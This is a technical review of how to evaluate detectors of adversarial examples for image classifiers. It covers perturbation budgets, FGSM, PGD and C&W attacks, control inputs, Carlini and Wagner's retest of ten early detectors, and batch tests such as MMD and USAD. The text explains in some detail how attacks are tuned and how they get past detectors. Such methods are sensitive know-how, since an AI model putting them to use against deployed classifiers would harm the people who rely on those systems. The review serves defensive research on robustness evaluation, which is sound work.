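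With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can change both black and white pixels to middle grey, and so can turn any image into the same grey rectangle. Mądry and colleagues used this fact to criticise an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. No classifier can recognise objects in a grey rectangle, so the reported accuracy was high because the attack was weak.

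The size of a budget depends on the scale of the inputs. Many networks standardise their inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25, a budget of 8/255 in pixels becomes about 0.125 in the network's units. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1 and got an error rate of 87.15%, but they had preprocessed the images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Their 0.1 was therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation, not 25 grey levels.

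### Why tiny budgets suffice in high dimension

The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues also shows how much more an attack changes the output than random noise of the same size. In a linear model with weights w₁, …, wₙ, the attack raises the output by ε‖w‖₁, where the L1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel moves up or down by ε. The average shift in the output is zero. The tosses are independent, so their variances add up to ε²(w₁² + … + wₙ²), and the typical shift is the square root of that, ε‖w‖₂. The attack therefore beats the noise by a factor of

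‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂ ≤ √n.

The limit of √n comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and a model reaches it when all its weights have the same absolute size. The factor is then 28 on MNIST and 55 on CIFAR-10. Weights that follow a bell curve around zero give about 80% of the maximum, or 22 and 44. If a single pixel carries all the weight, the factor is 1 and the attack has no advantage over choosing signs at random.

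A control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues fits this account. They trained MNIST networks on images with random noise to see whether noise could replace adversarial training. A network trained without noise misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. One trained with random changes of ±ε to each pixel misclassified 86.2%, and one trained with noise spread evenly between −ε and ε misclassified 90.4%. Random changes almost never line up with the weights, so the networks learned very little about changes that do.

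The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the budget an attack needs. Suppose all the weights have the same size w, and each pixel varies independently from image to image with standard deviation s. The model's output on clean images then has a standard deviation of sw√n, while the attack shifts it by εwn. The shift equals the standard deviation when ε = s/√n. With s = 0.25, this budget is 0.0045 on CIFAR-10, just over one grey level. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, it is about a sixth of a grey level. These estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude, because neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated and deep networks are not linear.

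Measured distances on CIFAR-10 are of this order. Carlini and Wagner ran a minimum-distance attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and found a mean L2 distance of 0.169. A change within an L-infinity budget of ε has an L2 length of at most ε√n, so an L-infinity attack would need a budget of at least 0.169/55.4, or 0.003 (0.8 of a grey level), to cover that distance. Their undefended MNIST network had a mean distance of 2.05, which requires a budget of at least 0.073, or 19 grey levels. These are estimates, because the attack may not have found the shortest change and it aimed at a chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. Still, they help explain why MNIST experiments use budgets of 0.1 to 0.3 while CIFAR-10 experiments use a few grey levels.

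When a model has fewer inputs, the attacker has fewer small changes to add up. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, attacked a small network, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, that predicts credit defaults from tabular data. The budget was 0.05 of a standard deviation for each feature, and PGD took ten steps of 0.01. Baviskar chose this budget as the largest change that would still look plausible in a financial record, citing earlier work on tabular data for the value. An FGSM attack lowered the AUROC of the credit model (not of a detector) from 0.735 to 0.658. A table with 25 columns would limit the attack's advantage over noise to a factor of 5, which may be part of the reason the drop was much smaller than those on images.

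### Reasons to keep the budget small

When an attack changes a classifier's label for an image, the new label is an error only if the image still shows what it showed before. Carlini and colleagues note that the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes this. If the budget is large enough for the perturbation to change what the image shows, the new label may be correct, and the detector test then counts a correct answer as an attack.

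Whether a digit stays readable depends on the kind of change as well as its L2 length. According to Carlini and colleagues, the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 allows L2 changes of up to 8.4, which is nearly as far, but the digits usually stay readable because the change is only a faint grey. An L2 attack can instead draw or erase a stroke, and Mądry and colleagues found that L2 changes of 4.5 on MNIST were large enough to confuse a person.

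Small undefended networks also fail long before the budget gets that large, so raising it adds few successes. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network with a test accuracy of 87%. At 8/255, AutoAttack succeeded on every image, PGD on 99.27% and FGSM on 95.08%. A larger budget could have raised PGD's success rate by at most 0.73 percentage points.

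*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders* (2023), a small-scale study that increased the budget from zero, reports that PGD at 0.30 cut a classifier's accuracy from 99.22% to 1.18% on MNIST and from 92.06% to 29.34% on Fashion-MNIST. The 29.34% is suspiciously high for an undefended network when the attack can change every pixel by up to 76 grey levels. The attack probably had too few steps or a poor step size, and running it for longer would show whether that was the cause.

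Attacks that use little compute are also more reliable at small budgets. The linear part of the change in the loss grows in proportion to ε, while the leading error in the linear approximation grows with ε², so halving the budget roughly halves the error relative to the linear part. Mądry and colleagues observed that at small budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find examples close to those PGD finds.

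Training results support this indirectly, because a network trained only on FGSM images can resist stronger attacks only if those images resemble the worst ones within the budget. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM images. At a budget of 2/255, plain FGSM training gave 74.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, and three modified versions gave between 71.47% and 76.14%. At larger budgets, FGSM training with or without random starts led to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy stays high on clean images but falls almost to zero under attack. An experimenter with little computing power can therefore rely on short attacks at one or two grey levels, although the borderline images discussed in the previous section may need more steps.

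### Keeping differences measurable

An attack that breaks every network cannot show which one is more robust. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025), which compared 326 ImageNet classifiers, gives this reason for not using AutoAttack in its main benchmark. The benchmark uses FGSM and PGD at 8/255 and divides each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy. The mean score was 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Under AutoAttack the mean fell to 0.04 and the standard deviation to 0.03, and nearly all the networks without adversarial training scored below 0.1.

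The collapse also distorted the overall ranking, which combined each network's distance from the mean on nine qualities, measured in standard deviations. An adversarially trained network with a score of 0.65 was about 20 standard deviations above the AutoAttack mean, so this one quality outweighed the other eight. As a result, the top five networks were all adversarially trained.

Hesse and colleagues changed the strength of the attack rather than the budget, but a larger budget has the same effect on accuracy. Their printed formula for PGD takes ten steps of 8/255 each and shows no clip, so readers can't tell from it how far the pixels could move. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) set the budget ε for each network so that the best attack left an accuracy of roughly 50%. The paper's own L-infinity attack then lowered accuracy by between 0.1% and 14.0% more than the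 attacks it was compared with. A gap of 14 points could not have appeared if the older attacks had already reduced accuracy to 2%.

A detector test works best when almost every attack succeeds, so that the positives really are adversarial examples, and when the detector's score stays clearly below its maximum. If ten detectors all have an AUROC of 0.999 at a large budget, the test cannot rank them, but a smaller budget may separate them. Lorenz and colleagues call AutoAttack at 8/255 "unrealistically strong" because even simple detectors recognise its images almost perfectly.

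### The size of the change as a giveaway

Large changes are easy to detect partly because of their size. A full change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has an L2 length of up to 1.74, about ten times the mean of 0.169 for the minimum-distance attack on Carlini and Wagner's undefended network. Even a full change of one grey level can be longer than that mean.

Most PGD images do not reach the full length, because some pixels end up inside their limits and clipping to the range from 0 to 1 shortens other changes. But the random start alone has an L2 length of about ε√(n/3) before clipping. At 8/255 this is 1.00, so before the first step a PGD image is already about six times as far from the original as the average minimum-distance example. If the attack stops as soon as the label changes, much of the final change may be this random noise.

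The detector doesn't have the original image, so it cannot measure the perturbation's length directly, but it can detect that an image is rougher than natural ones. In a patch of clear sky, neighbouring pixels may differ by a grey level or two, so a pattern of plus and minus eight levels stands out. A detector that measures only roughness could score very well on PGD at 8/255 without responding to anything about the classifier's mistake. At one or two levels, the pattern is much closer to the image's own variation, and a high score is harder to explain by roughness alone.

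Clean images from a file contain only whole grey levels (multiples of 1/255), while PGD usually produces values in between. However small the budget, a detector with access to exact pixel values could use this difference to separate clean images from attacked ones perfectly. To prevent this, the experimenter can round the attacked images to whole levels and then check that they still fool the classifier. At budgets of one or two levels, rounding can make a fair number of attacks fail.

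### When attacks fail

If the budget is too small, the network still classifies many attacked images correctly. The budget needed depends on the network. PGD attacks at 8/255 succeed on almost every image against an undefended network, but more than half of them failed against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

Failed attacks affect the AUROC in a simple way. The AUROC is an average over pairs of attacked and clean images, so if a share *s* of the attacks succeeds,

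AUROC(all) = s × AUROC(successful) + (1 − s) × AUROC(failed).

Suppose 60% of the attacks succeed, and a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on the successful attacks and 0.55 on the failed ones. Its combined AUROC is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.79, which makes a good detector of successful attacks look mediocre. A detector that reacts to any perturbation might score 0.95 on both groups and therefore 0.95 overall, but the combined score would not show that 40% of the attacked images were harmless. Reporting the success rate and a separate AUROC for each group distinguishes these cases.

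Scoring only the successful attacks creates a selection problem. At a small budget, attacks succeed mainly on images that the classifier was already close to labeling differently, and those images may be unusual even before the attack. If the negatives include all clean images, a detector may pick out the vulnerable images rather than the attacked ones. Using only the clean originals of the successful attacks as negatives solves this, because each positive then differs from its matching negative only by the attack.

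Lorenz and colleagues calculate the attack success rate under detection by multiplying the attack's success rate by the detector's false negative rate, which is the share of attacked images the detector misses. If 60% of the attacks succeed and the detector misses 20% of attacked images, the result is 12%. This product is correct only if the detector misses successful and failed attacks equally often. Otherwise, the false negative rate must be measured on successful attacks alone.

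An attacker facing a detector may not want the largest budget. A larger budget raises the success rate but usually makes the attack easier to detect, so the share of attacks that both succeed and evade detection can peak at an intermediate budget. A test that uses only one large budget may therefore miss more dangerous attacks at smaller budgets.

### Sweeping the budget

Repeating the test at several budgets and plotting the classifier's accuracy against the budget avoids having to pick one value in advance. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that an attack's success rate is highly sensitive to the budget, ε, and that an attack may do well at one value and poorly at another.

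Suppose networks A and B are each tested on five images. The smallest changes that fool A are 1, 1, 1, 7 and 7 grey levels, while for B the smallest change is 3 levels on every image. At a budget of 2, A classifies 40% of the images correctly and B classifies all of them correctly. At a budget of 4, A still classifies 40% correctly, but B classifies none correctly. Neither budget alone gives a fair comparison. The area under each network's curve of accuracy against budget equals its mean smallest change, which is 3.4 levels for A and 3.0 for B. *Evaluating the Evaluators* points out that such areas also depend on clean accuracy, so they do not allow fair comparisons between networks whose clean accuracy differs.

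Crossings like this occur among real networks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Frontiers* that moving the budget away from the standard value in *RobustBench* changed the rank of nearly every defence. On ImageNet, all ten networks they ranked under L-infinity attacks moved by at least two places. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places under L2 attacks. To estimate the whole curve, they run a pool of minimum-distance attacks on each image, keep the smallest change that any attack finds, and count how many images need a change larger than each budget.

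PGD needs a separate run for each budget, so Carlini and colleagues suggest using a binary search to find the smallest budget that succeeds on each image. The experimenter tries a smaller budget after a success and a larger one after a failure. Seven runs narrow a range of 0 to 32 grey levels to a quarter of a level. Plotting the success rate against the budget can also reveal a faulty attack, because the rate should never fall as the budget grows and should eventually reach 100%.

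Before running the detector, the experimenter can plot this curve and choose the smallest budget at which nearly every attack succeeds as the main setting. Choosing the budget from the detector's scores would be a form of tuning on the test data. The detector's results at smaller and larger budgets then show whether its performance depends on the size of the change.

A sweep that covers only large budgets is less informative. *PASA* (2024) introduces a detector and tests it with FGSM and PGD at 8, 16, 32 and 64 grey levels, using 40 steps for PGD. Lorenz and colleagues consider even the smallest of these budgets unrealistically strong. The largest, about 0.25, exceeds the 0.2 at which Carlini and colleagues found most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. Adding 1, 2 and 4 levels would have tested the detector where the size of the change helps it least.

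### Control inputs

Even with a small budget, a high score doesn't show what the detector responds to. The detector could be responding to any change to the image, any mistake by the classifier, or something specific to changes made with the gradient. Testing it on extra groups of inputs can separate these possibilities.

| Input | Flagged by a detector of any change | Flagged by a detector of mistakes | Flagged by a detector of gradient-made changes |
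|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image, correct label | No | No | No |
| Clean image, wrong label | No | Yes | No |
| Random noise of the same size, correct label | Yes | No | No |
| Failed attack | Yes | No | Yes |
| Successful attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ordinary test uses only the top and bottom rows, where all three detectors behave identically. Failed attacks are a nuisance when counted as positives, but they make a useful control when scored separately. Real detectors won't match the table so clearly, but their scores on the middle three rows still indicate which description fits best.

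*When Not to Classify* (2017) used random noise as a control in its FGSM tests. It added Gaussian noise to clean images, matching the mean and variance of the FGSM changes, and treated the noisy images as negatives. To keep the comparison fair, it also trained the classifier on noisy images and made new attacks against that classifier. It added no noise on CIFAR-10, arguing that colour images are already noisy. That exception is hard to defend, because both clean and attacked images contain natural noise, but only the attacked ones have the extra change that the control is meant to match.

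Matching the variance equalises the typical size of the change but not its exact form. A closer control is to flip the sign of the attack's change at each pixel at random and add the result to the original image. Before the final clip to the valid range, this noise changes each pixel by the same magnitude as the attack does, so its L-infinity and L2 norms are the same. The random flips remove the alignment with the gradient and any smooth pattern in the signs.

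Some studies, such as *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017), report separate detection rates for clean, noisy and attacked images. That paper also gives the mean L2 norm of each attack's changes, so a reader can check whether the detector flags harmless noise and whether the attacks it catches are just those with the largest changes. However, the test noise came from the same algorithm as the training noise, so the detector had already seen that kind of noise.

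Clean images that a network misclassifies can be used to test whether a detector responds to attacks or only to mistakes. *DLA* (2019) describes a detector that looks for unusual patterns of activity in a network's dense layers, and argues that attacks cause distinctive patterns that ordinary errors do not. The detector failed to find ordinary errors when they were treated as attacks, which counts against the idea that it merely recognises mistakes. Noisy images lowered its performance by at most 10%, which suggests that noise alone does not make it fail.

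This control can have too little data. Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network had 99.4% accuracy, or about 60 errors on the 10,000 standard test images. Their CIFAR-10 network had 91.5% accuracy, or about 850 errors. With 60 images, one extra alarm changes the measured alarm rate by 1.7 percentage points, so a small MNIST experiment can reveal only large differences in this group.

### Real attackers and small changes

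In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues objected to limiting attacks to small changes. They argued that most papers on defences had studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. An attacker has to keep a change invisible only if someone can compare the result with the original, which they found is seldom the case in real situations.

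Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. The stream has to remain watchable, but it need not look identical to the broadcast. Viewers want the attacker to succeed and will tolerate cropping, a large border or a recording of a television screen. Gilmer and colleagues call such changes content-preserving. Other attackers have even more freedom. Some can submit any input that looks genuine to a person, some any input with the required content (malware, for instance, has to keep working), and some any input at all. None of these attackers is restricted to changing each pixel by at most eight grey levels.

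The objection holds against anyone who presents a small L-infinity test as evidence that a system is secure. It is weaker against using the test as a measuring tool, and Gilmer and colleagues leave research with other aims out of their argument. A bounded attack is reproducible and finds failures that random testing would miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, while a search aimed at it might find it quickly.

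Gilmer and colleagues' point about who moves first applies more directly to detectors. If an attacker settles on a procedure before the defender builds the defence, that procedure produces a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can collect samples and learn to recognise them. This is true of a fixed PGD attack when the detector is built afterwards, so the attack's images keep the same statistical traces whatever the detector does. Reducing the budget makes those traces fainter but doesn't let the attacker respond to the detector.

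## Ten early detectors retested with a stronger attack

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner showed how often a detector that recognises one fixed attack misses another. They retested the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. Seven of the ten had no public code, so they rebuilt those from the papers' descriptions.

Some of the papers had relied on FGSM or JSMA. Carlini and Wagner used their own C&W attack, which is an L2 minimum-distance attack rather than a form of PGD. It looks for a changed image x′ that minimises

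‖x′ − x‖² + c × ℓ(x′).

The first term is the squared L2 length of the change. The second is a penalty that applies until the classifier gives x′ the target label, a wrong label that the attacker chooses in advance. In its basic form, ℓ is the largest other logit minus the target class's logit, and it stays at zero once the target class leads. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the second class as the target, ℓ is 1. The attack sets the constant c by binary search, because a value that is too small doesn't produce the target label and one that is too large makes the change bigger than it needs to be.

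This attack sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. It ends up just past the point where the label changes, whereas PGD may keep going. The mean L2 perturbation length of 0.169 on CIFAR-10 in the previous section comes from this attack.

The C&W attack differs from FGSM in its norm, in the size of its changes and in targeting a chosen label. A detector that fails on C&W images may therefore still work on PGD images.

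### How the detectors compute their scores

Three of the ten detectors use a second classifier trained on attacked images. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, retrain the original network with an extra class for attacked inputs. Gong, Wang and Ku train a separate network that takes only the image as input. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attach a small network to a middle layer of the classifier. They train the classifier as usual, freeze its weights and attack every training image. They then train the small network to output 0 for the originals and 1 for the attacked copies. Its output, between 0 and 1, is the score.

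Another three use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in pixel space along which the training images vary most. These directions are called components and are ordered by how much the images vary along them. Any image is the average training image plus some amount of each component, and these amounts are its coefficients. Hendrycks and Gimpel, in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016), divide each coefficient by its standard deviation on clean images (whitening). Their score is the variance of the whitened coefficients for the late components. Li and Li apply PCA to the outputs of the network's convolutional layers and give the results to a series of linear classifiers. Bhagoji and colleagues feed only the first components to the image classifier. Their method doesn't flag images as adversarial, and the retest includes no fixed-attack result for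 it.

Two detectors compare distributions. One, by Grosse and colleagues, works on whole batches of images and appears later in this section. The other, by Feinman and colleagues, estimates how densely clean training images surround an input x in the last hidden layer:

K(x) = (1/N) × Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²).

In this formula, h is the layer's output, and the sum is over the N training images s whose label matches the classifier's prediction for x. The constant σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. With σ = 1 and three training images at distances of 0.5, 1 and 2, the terms are 0.78, 0.37 and 0.02, and K is 0.39. At distances of 2, 2 and 3, K is 0.012. The detector flags inputs with a low K.

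The last two methods disturb the network or the image and check whether the prediction stays the same. Feinman and colleagues run the network many times on the same input with dropout, which switches off random units on each run, and add up the variances of the class probabilities. If two runs give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), each probability has a variance of 0.09, so the score is 0.18. Two runs that give (0.95, 0.05) and (0.93, 0.07) score 0.0002. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and, in their first test, a threshold of 0.02. Li and Li's second method replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 square around it before classification. If an attack moved the nine pixels up or down by ε at random, their average would typically move by only ε/3, while smooth parts of the picture would barely change.

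### Results on the new attack

The table shows the share of attacked images that each method caught, with the false positive rate (FPR) where the retest gives one.

| Method | Simple attacks | C&W on MNIST | C&W on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | Nearly 100% | 98.5% | 70% (FPR 40%) |
| Separate network | Nearly 100% | 98% | 70% (FPR 40%) |
| Network on a middle layer | 99% | Not tested | 81% (FPR 28%) |
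| PCA of the image | No rate given | Works | Fails |
| PCA of hidden layers, first stage | 80% (FPR 0%) | 62% (FPR 37%) | 56% (FPR 40%) |
| Density in the last hidden layer | No rate given | Works | Fails |
| Dropout | 96% (FPR under 1%) | 75% | 95% |
| Blur | Removes FGSM attacks | Corrects 80% of labels | No rate given |

The simple attacks were FGSM and JSMA, except in the hidden-layer PCA row. The figure in that row comes from Li and Li's own test on ImageNet, which used the original attack by Szegedy and colleagues.

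The measured performance of Metzen and colleagues' detector depends heavily on which attacks are used as positives. It caught 99% of the simple attacks, but only 81% of the C&W attacks while flagging 28% of clean images. On a test set with equal numbers of C&W-attacked and clean images, its accuracy would be 76.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of this drop may come from poor training. Carlini and Wagner found the detector very difficult to train and reported the best version they could get. Metzen and colleagues had a similar problem on ten ImageNet classes. A detector they trained on an L2 version of the basic iterative method at the smallest budget did no better than chance. Another, trained at three times that budget, recognised the same small attacks with 78% accuracy, so the traces were there to learn and the first detector had missed them.

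The original paper's experiments were also closer to a small PGD test than the retest was. They used the basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random start. On CIFAR-10, it took ten steps of one grey level, with budgets of one to four levels. The attacks also included DeepFool, a minimum-distance attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest class boundary. Across all the attacks, the detector's accuracy was above 80% whenever the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%, and above 90% whenever it fell below 10%. So this detector recognised small iterative attacks fairly easily when it had trained on the same kind of attack.

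Metzen and colleagues found that a detector trained on attacks with a large perturbation budget did poorly on attacks with a small one, while the reverse worked reasonably well. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that Gong and colleagues saw the same weakness in their detector with FGSM and the basic iterative method. An experimenter who trains a detector at 8/255 therefore can't assume it works at 2/255.

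Li and Li's series of classifiers accepts an image only if every stage accepts it, so false alarms can accumulate. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the series originally detected more than 85% of attacked images. The design works well when each stage has almost no false alarms, as the first stage did in the original test. But if five independent stages each flag 37% of clean images, only 0.63⁵, or about 10%, pass them all. In the retest, the full series flagged 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10, even though Carlini and Wagner had trained it on C&W images.

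The density score was even less useful on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the attacked images had a higher density than their originals. A rule that flags low density would therefore usually rank the original as more suspicious. This can happen because the score compares an attacked image with training images of its new, wrong label. Later detectors that measure distance in hidden layers use other scores.

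Dropout is an exception to the pattern that stronger attacks are harder to detect. Its detection rate fell from 96% to 75% on MNIST, but it detected 95% of C&W attacks on CIFAR-10, plausibly because a minimum-distance attack leaves the image just past a class boundary, where switching off a few units can change the prediction. This would also explain why blurring corrected so many labels. PGD often pushes an image much further into the wrong class, so these results may not hold for PGD. The 95% is also hard to judge because Carlini and Wagner don't give a false positive rate for it, although they recommend reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

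All ten methods also failed against detector-aware attacks.

### The border of an MNIST image

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector worked on MNIST for a reason that has little to do with adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner measured the average size of each of the 784 PCA coefficients on clean and attacked digits. The early coefficients were the same size in both groups, but the late ones were far larger on the attacked digits.

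The difference came from the border pixels. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the 28 by 28 grid, so pixels near the border are almost always zero. PCA orders components from most to least variance, so the border pixels dominate the last ones. On the training images, the last 74 components together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. A typical attack makes some border pixels slightly positive, which is enough to make the late coefficients much larger than they are on clean images.

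Whitening increases the contrast. Suppose a late coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.001 on clean images and the attack shifts it by 0.01. After whitening, the shift is 10, while clean values are mostly between −2 and 2.

PGD is particularly easy to detect this way because its random start gives each of the 108 pixels in the outermost ring an even chance of becoming positive before the first step. The chance that all of them stay at zero is 1 in 2¹⁰⁸. A program that flags any digit with a nonzero pixel in that ring would catch nearly every PGD image at any budget, with very few false alarms, and would need no information about the classifier.

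CIFAR-10 photographs fill the whole frame, so their edge pixels vary as much as the others. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the measurement on these images, they found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images. They therefore recommend testing every detector on more than MNIST.

The random-noise control from the previous section would also have exposed the artefact on MNIST itself. Noise of the same size disturbs the border just as an attack does, so the detector would have flagged noisy digits that the classifier still labelled correctly.

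The second classifiers may have used the same shortcut. The classifier with an extra class and the separate network both take the whole image as input, and both caught about 98% of C&W attacks on MNIST but did badly on CIFAR-10. The retest did not include a check for the shortcut, but covering the border before training would show whether they used it.

### Testing a whole batch

The batch detector of Grosse and colleagues tests whether a set of suspect images comes from the same distribution as a set of known clean images. It doesn't score single images. Averaging over many images may reveal traces that are too weak to identify one attacked image.

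The test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on a measure of similarity between two images called a kernel. Grosse and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ²), on the pixels. The squared MMD is

(average similarity of two clean images) + (average similarity of two suspect images) − 2 × (average similarity of a clean and a suspect image).

If these averages are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55, the squared MMD is 0.10. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages differ only by chance and the result is close to zero.

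A permutation test sets the threshold for the MMD. It repeatedly pools the images, shuffles them into two new groups and recomputes the MMD. If the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test flags the batch. About 5% of clean batches will exceed this threshold by chance. The share of attacked batches that the test flags is its power, or true positive rate for batches.

On MNIST, Grosse and colleagues needed only 50 FGSM images with a budget of 0.275, or 100 JSMA images, for the test to flag the batch in all 200 repetitions. But harmless changes such as mirroring also raised the MMD. It was 0.105 for clean images, 0.306 for mirrored clean digits, and 0.281 for FGSM images with a budget of 0.07.

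Carlini and Wagner found that the test could not detect their attack with 100 images. On CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000, the entire test set. The test's Gaussian kernel depends only on the distance between images, which the attack barely changes. As a rough estimate, if each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.25, the average squared distance between two CIFAR-10 images is 2 × 3,072 × 0.25², or 384. A C&W change with a length of 0.169 adds about 0.169², or 0.03, which is less than one part in 10,000. On MNIST, the same assumption gives a squared distance of 98 between digits, and the FGSM change that Grosse and colleagues had tested, 0.275 at every pixel, can add as much as 59.

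Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed such modifications in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*. They first ran the unmodified test on CIFAR-10 against six attacks, including FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, at perturbation budgets from 6/255 to 20/255. The test missed these attacks too, so its failure was not limited to the C&W attack.

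They blamed the Gaussian kernel on pixels for measuring image similarity poorly, the failure to tune its width σ, and the permutation test's assumption that the images in a batch are independent. That assumption is false if, for example, an attacker makes four versions of each picture, and the ordinary test can then raise false alarms more often than its stated 5%.

Gao and colleagues therefore computed similarity mainly from the classifier's second-to-last layer, tuned the kernel on part of the data, and replaced the shuffling with a method that allows for dependence. With batches of 500 images and a budget of 8/255, their test had the highest power of the tests they compared. They also applied the MMD to two later hidden-layer distance scores, but both versions flagged clean batches far more than 5% of the time.

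### USAD

A batch of 500 images is a lot to collect before raising an alarm. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, tried to make the test work with 50 images or fewer. They argue that the MMD mostly detects shifts in the average, while attacks also change the spread of the network's features. For example, a batch with features of −1 and 1 has the same average as a batch with features of −3 and 3, but a much smaller spread.

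Uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection (USAD) combines two measurements on the second-to-last layer. The first compares the spread of the clean batch with that of the suspect batch. With a Gaussian kernel, an image's similarity to itself is 1, so a batch's spread is 1 minus the average similarity between two different images in it. If that average is 0.6 for the clean batch and 0.4 for the suspect batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.6, and the measurement is their squared difference, 0.04.

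The second measurement tests how stable the features are. Attacked images often lie near a class boundary, so their features should be less stable. USAD adds random noise with a standard deviation of one grey level to each image 200 times and records how the features vary together. It then uses the MMD to compare these records between the clean and suspect batches. USAD combines the two measurements, accounting for how they vary together on clean data, and uses a permutation test to hold the false positive rate at 5%.

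Zhou and colleagues tested only attacks that fooled the classifier. PGD took five steps of ε/5. The table compares the power of their test with that of Gao and colleagues' feature-based MMD test on batches of 50 PGD images. A power of 0.05 is no better than the false positive rate.

| Budget | MMD, CIFAR-10 | USAD, CIFAR-10 | MMD, ImageNet | USAD, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.192 | 0.663 | 0.090 | 0.217 |
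| 2/255 | 0.200 | 0.925 | 0.169 | 0.813 |
| 3/255 | 0.381 | 1.000 | 0.274 | 0.933 |
| 4/255 | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.450 | 0.994 |
| 8/255 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

The two tests look almost equally good at 8/255 and differ clearly only at smaller budgets. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, USAD kept a power of 1.000 with ten images, while the older test's power fell to 0.292. The exact size of USAD's lead is uncertain because the paper gives the older test's power with 50 images as 0.832 in one table and 0.562 in another, apparently for the same network, attack and budget. USAD's power is 1.000 in both tables.

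USAD also did well on changes about as small as those that defeated the pixel-based test. The smallest budget in its L2 experiments on CIFAR-10 was 48/255, or about 0.19, which is close to the 0.169 mean length of the C&W changes. At that budget, its power was nearly 1 on AutoAttack and FGSM images. A detector-aware attack with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 lowered its power with ten images from 1.000 to 0.818.

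Combining the measurements, as USAD does, raises power in some settings and lowers it in others. On a wider network attacked at 4/255, the spread measurement alone had a power of 0.321 with 50 images, and USAD had 0.959. But on the original network, with only ten of the 50 images attacked, the spread measurement alone detected 77.8% of batches and USAD only 35.0%. With 20 attacked images, USAD detected 90.0%.

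USAD could also raise false alarms on inputs like mirrored digits, since any harmless change in the spread or stability of the features can trigger it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and require clean reference images that match those the system will receive in use.

The test also needs attacks to arrive close together. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and attacks arrive independently, only about 5% of batches of 50 contain an attack, and usually just one. A single attacked image is 2% of the batch, far below the 20% at which USAD missed most batches. The test would also flag up to one clean batch in 20.

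## Detection by distance in a network's hidden layers

USAD needs a batch of images, but other detectors use the hidden layers to score each image separately. Like the density score in the previous section, they record how the network responds to clean training images and flag any input whose response is too far from that record.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used detector of this kind, designed to catch both adversarial examples and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data. For example, an unaltered photograph of a house number is OOD for a network trained on CIFAR-10, but the network has to give it one of ten labels and may do so with high confidence.

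### The Mahalanobis score

For an image x, a hidden layer produces a list of numbers f(x), called features. The last hidden layer of Lee and colleagues' ResNet, a common type of image classifier, has 512 of them. Fitting the detector to this layer takes two calculations on clean training images:

1. For each class c, average the features of its images to get the class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from each image's features the mean of its own class, and compute how these differences vary together across all the images. The result is the covariance matrix S, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair.

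The score of a new image is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

D(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

A high D suggests that an image is adversarial. Lee and colleagues use −D as a measure of confidence and treat clean images as the positives, but reversing both the score and the labels leaves the AUROC unchanged.

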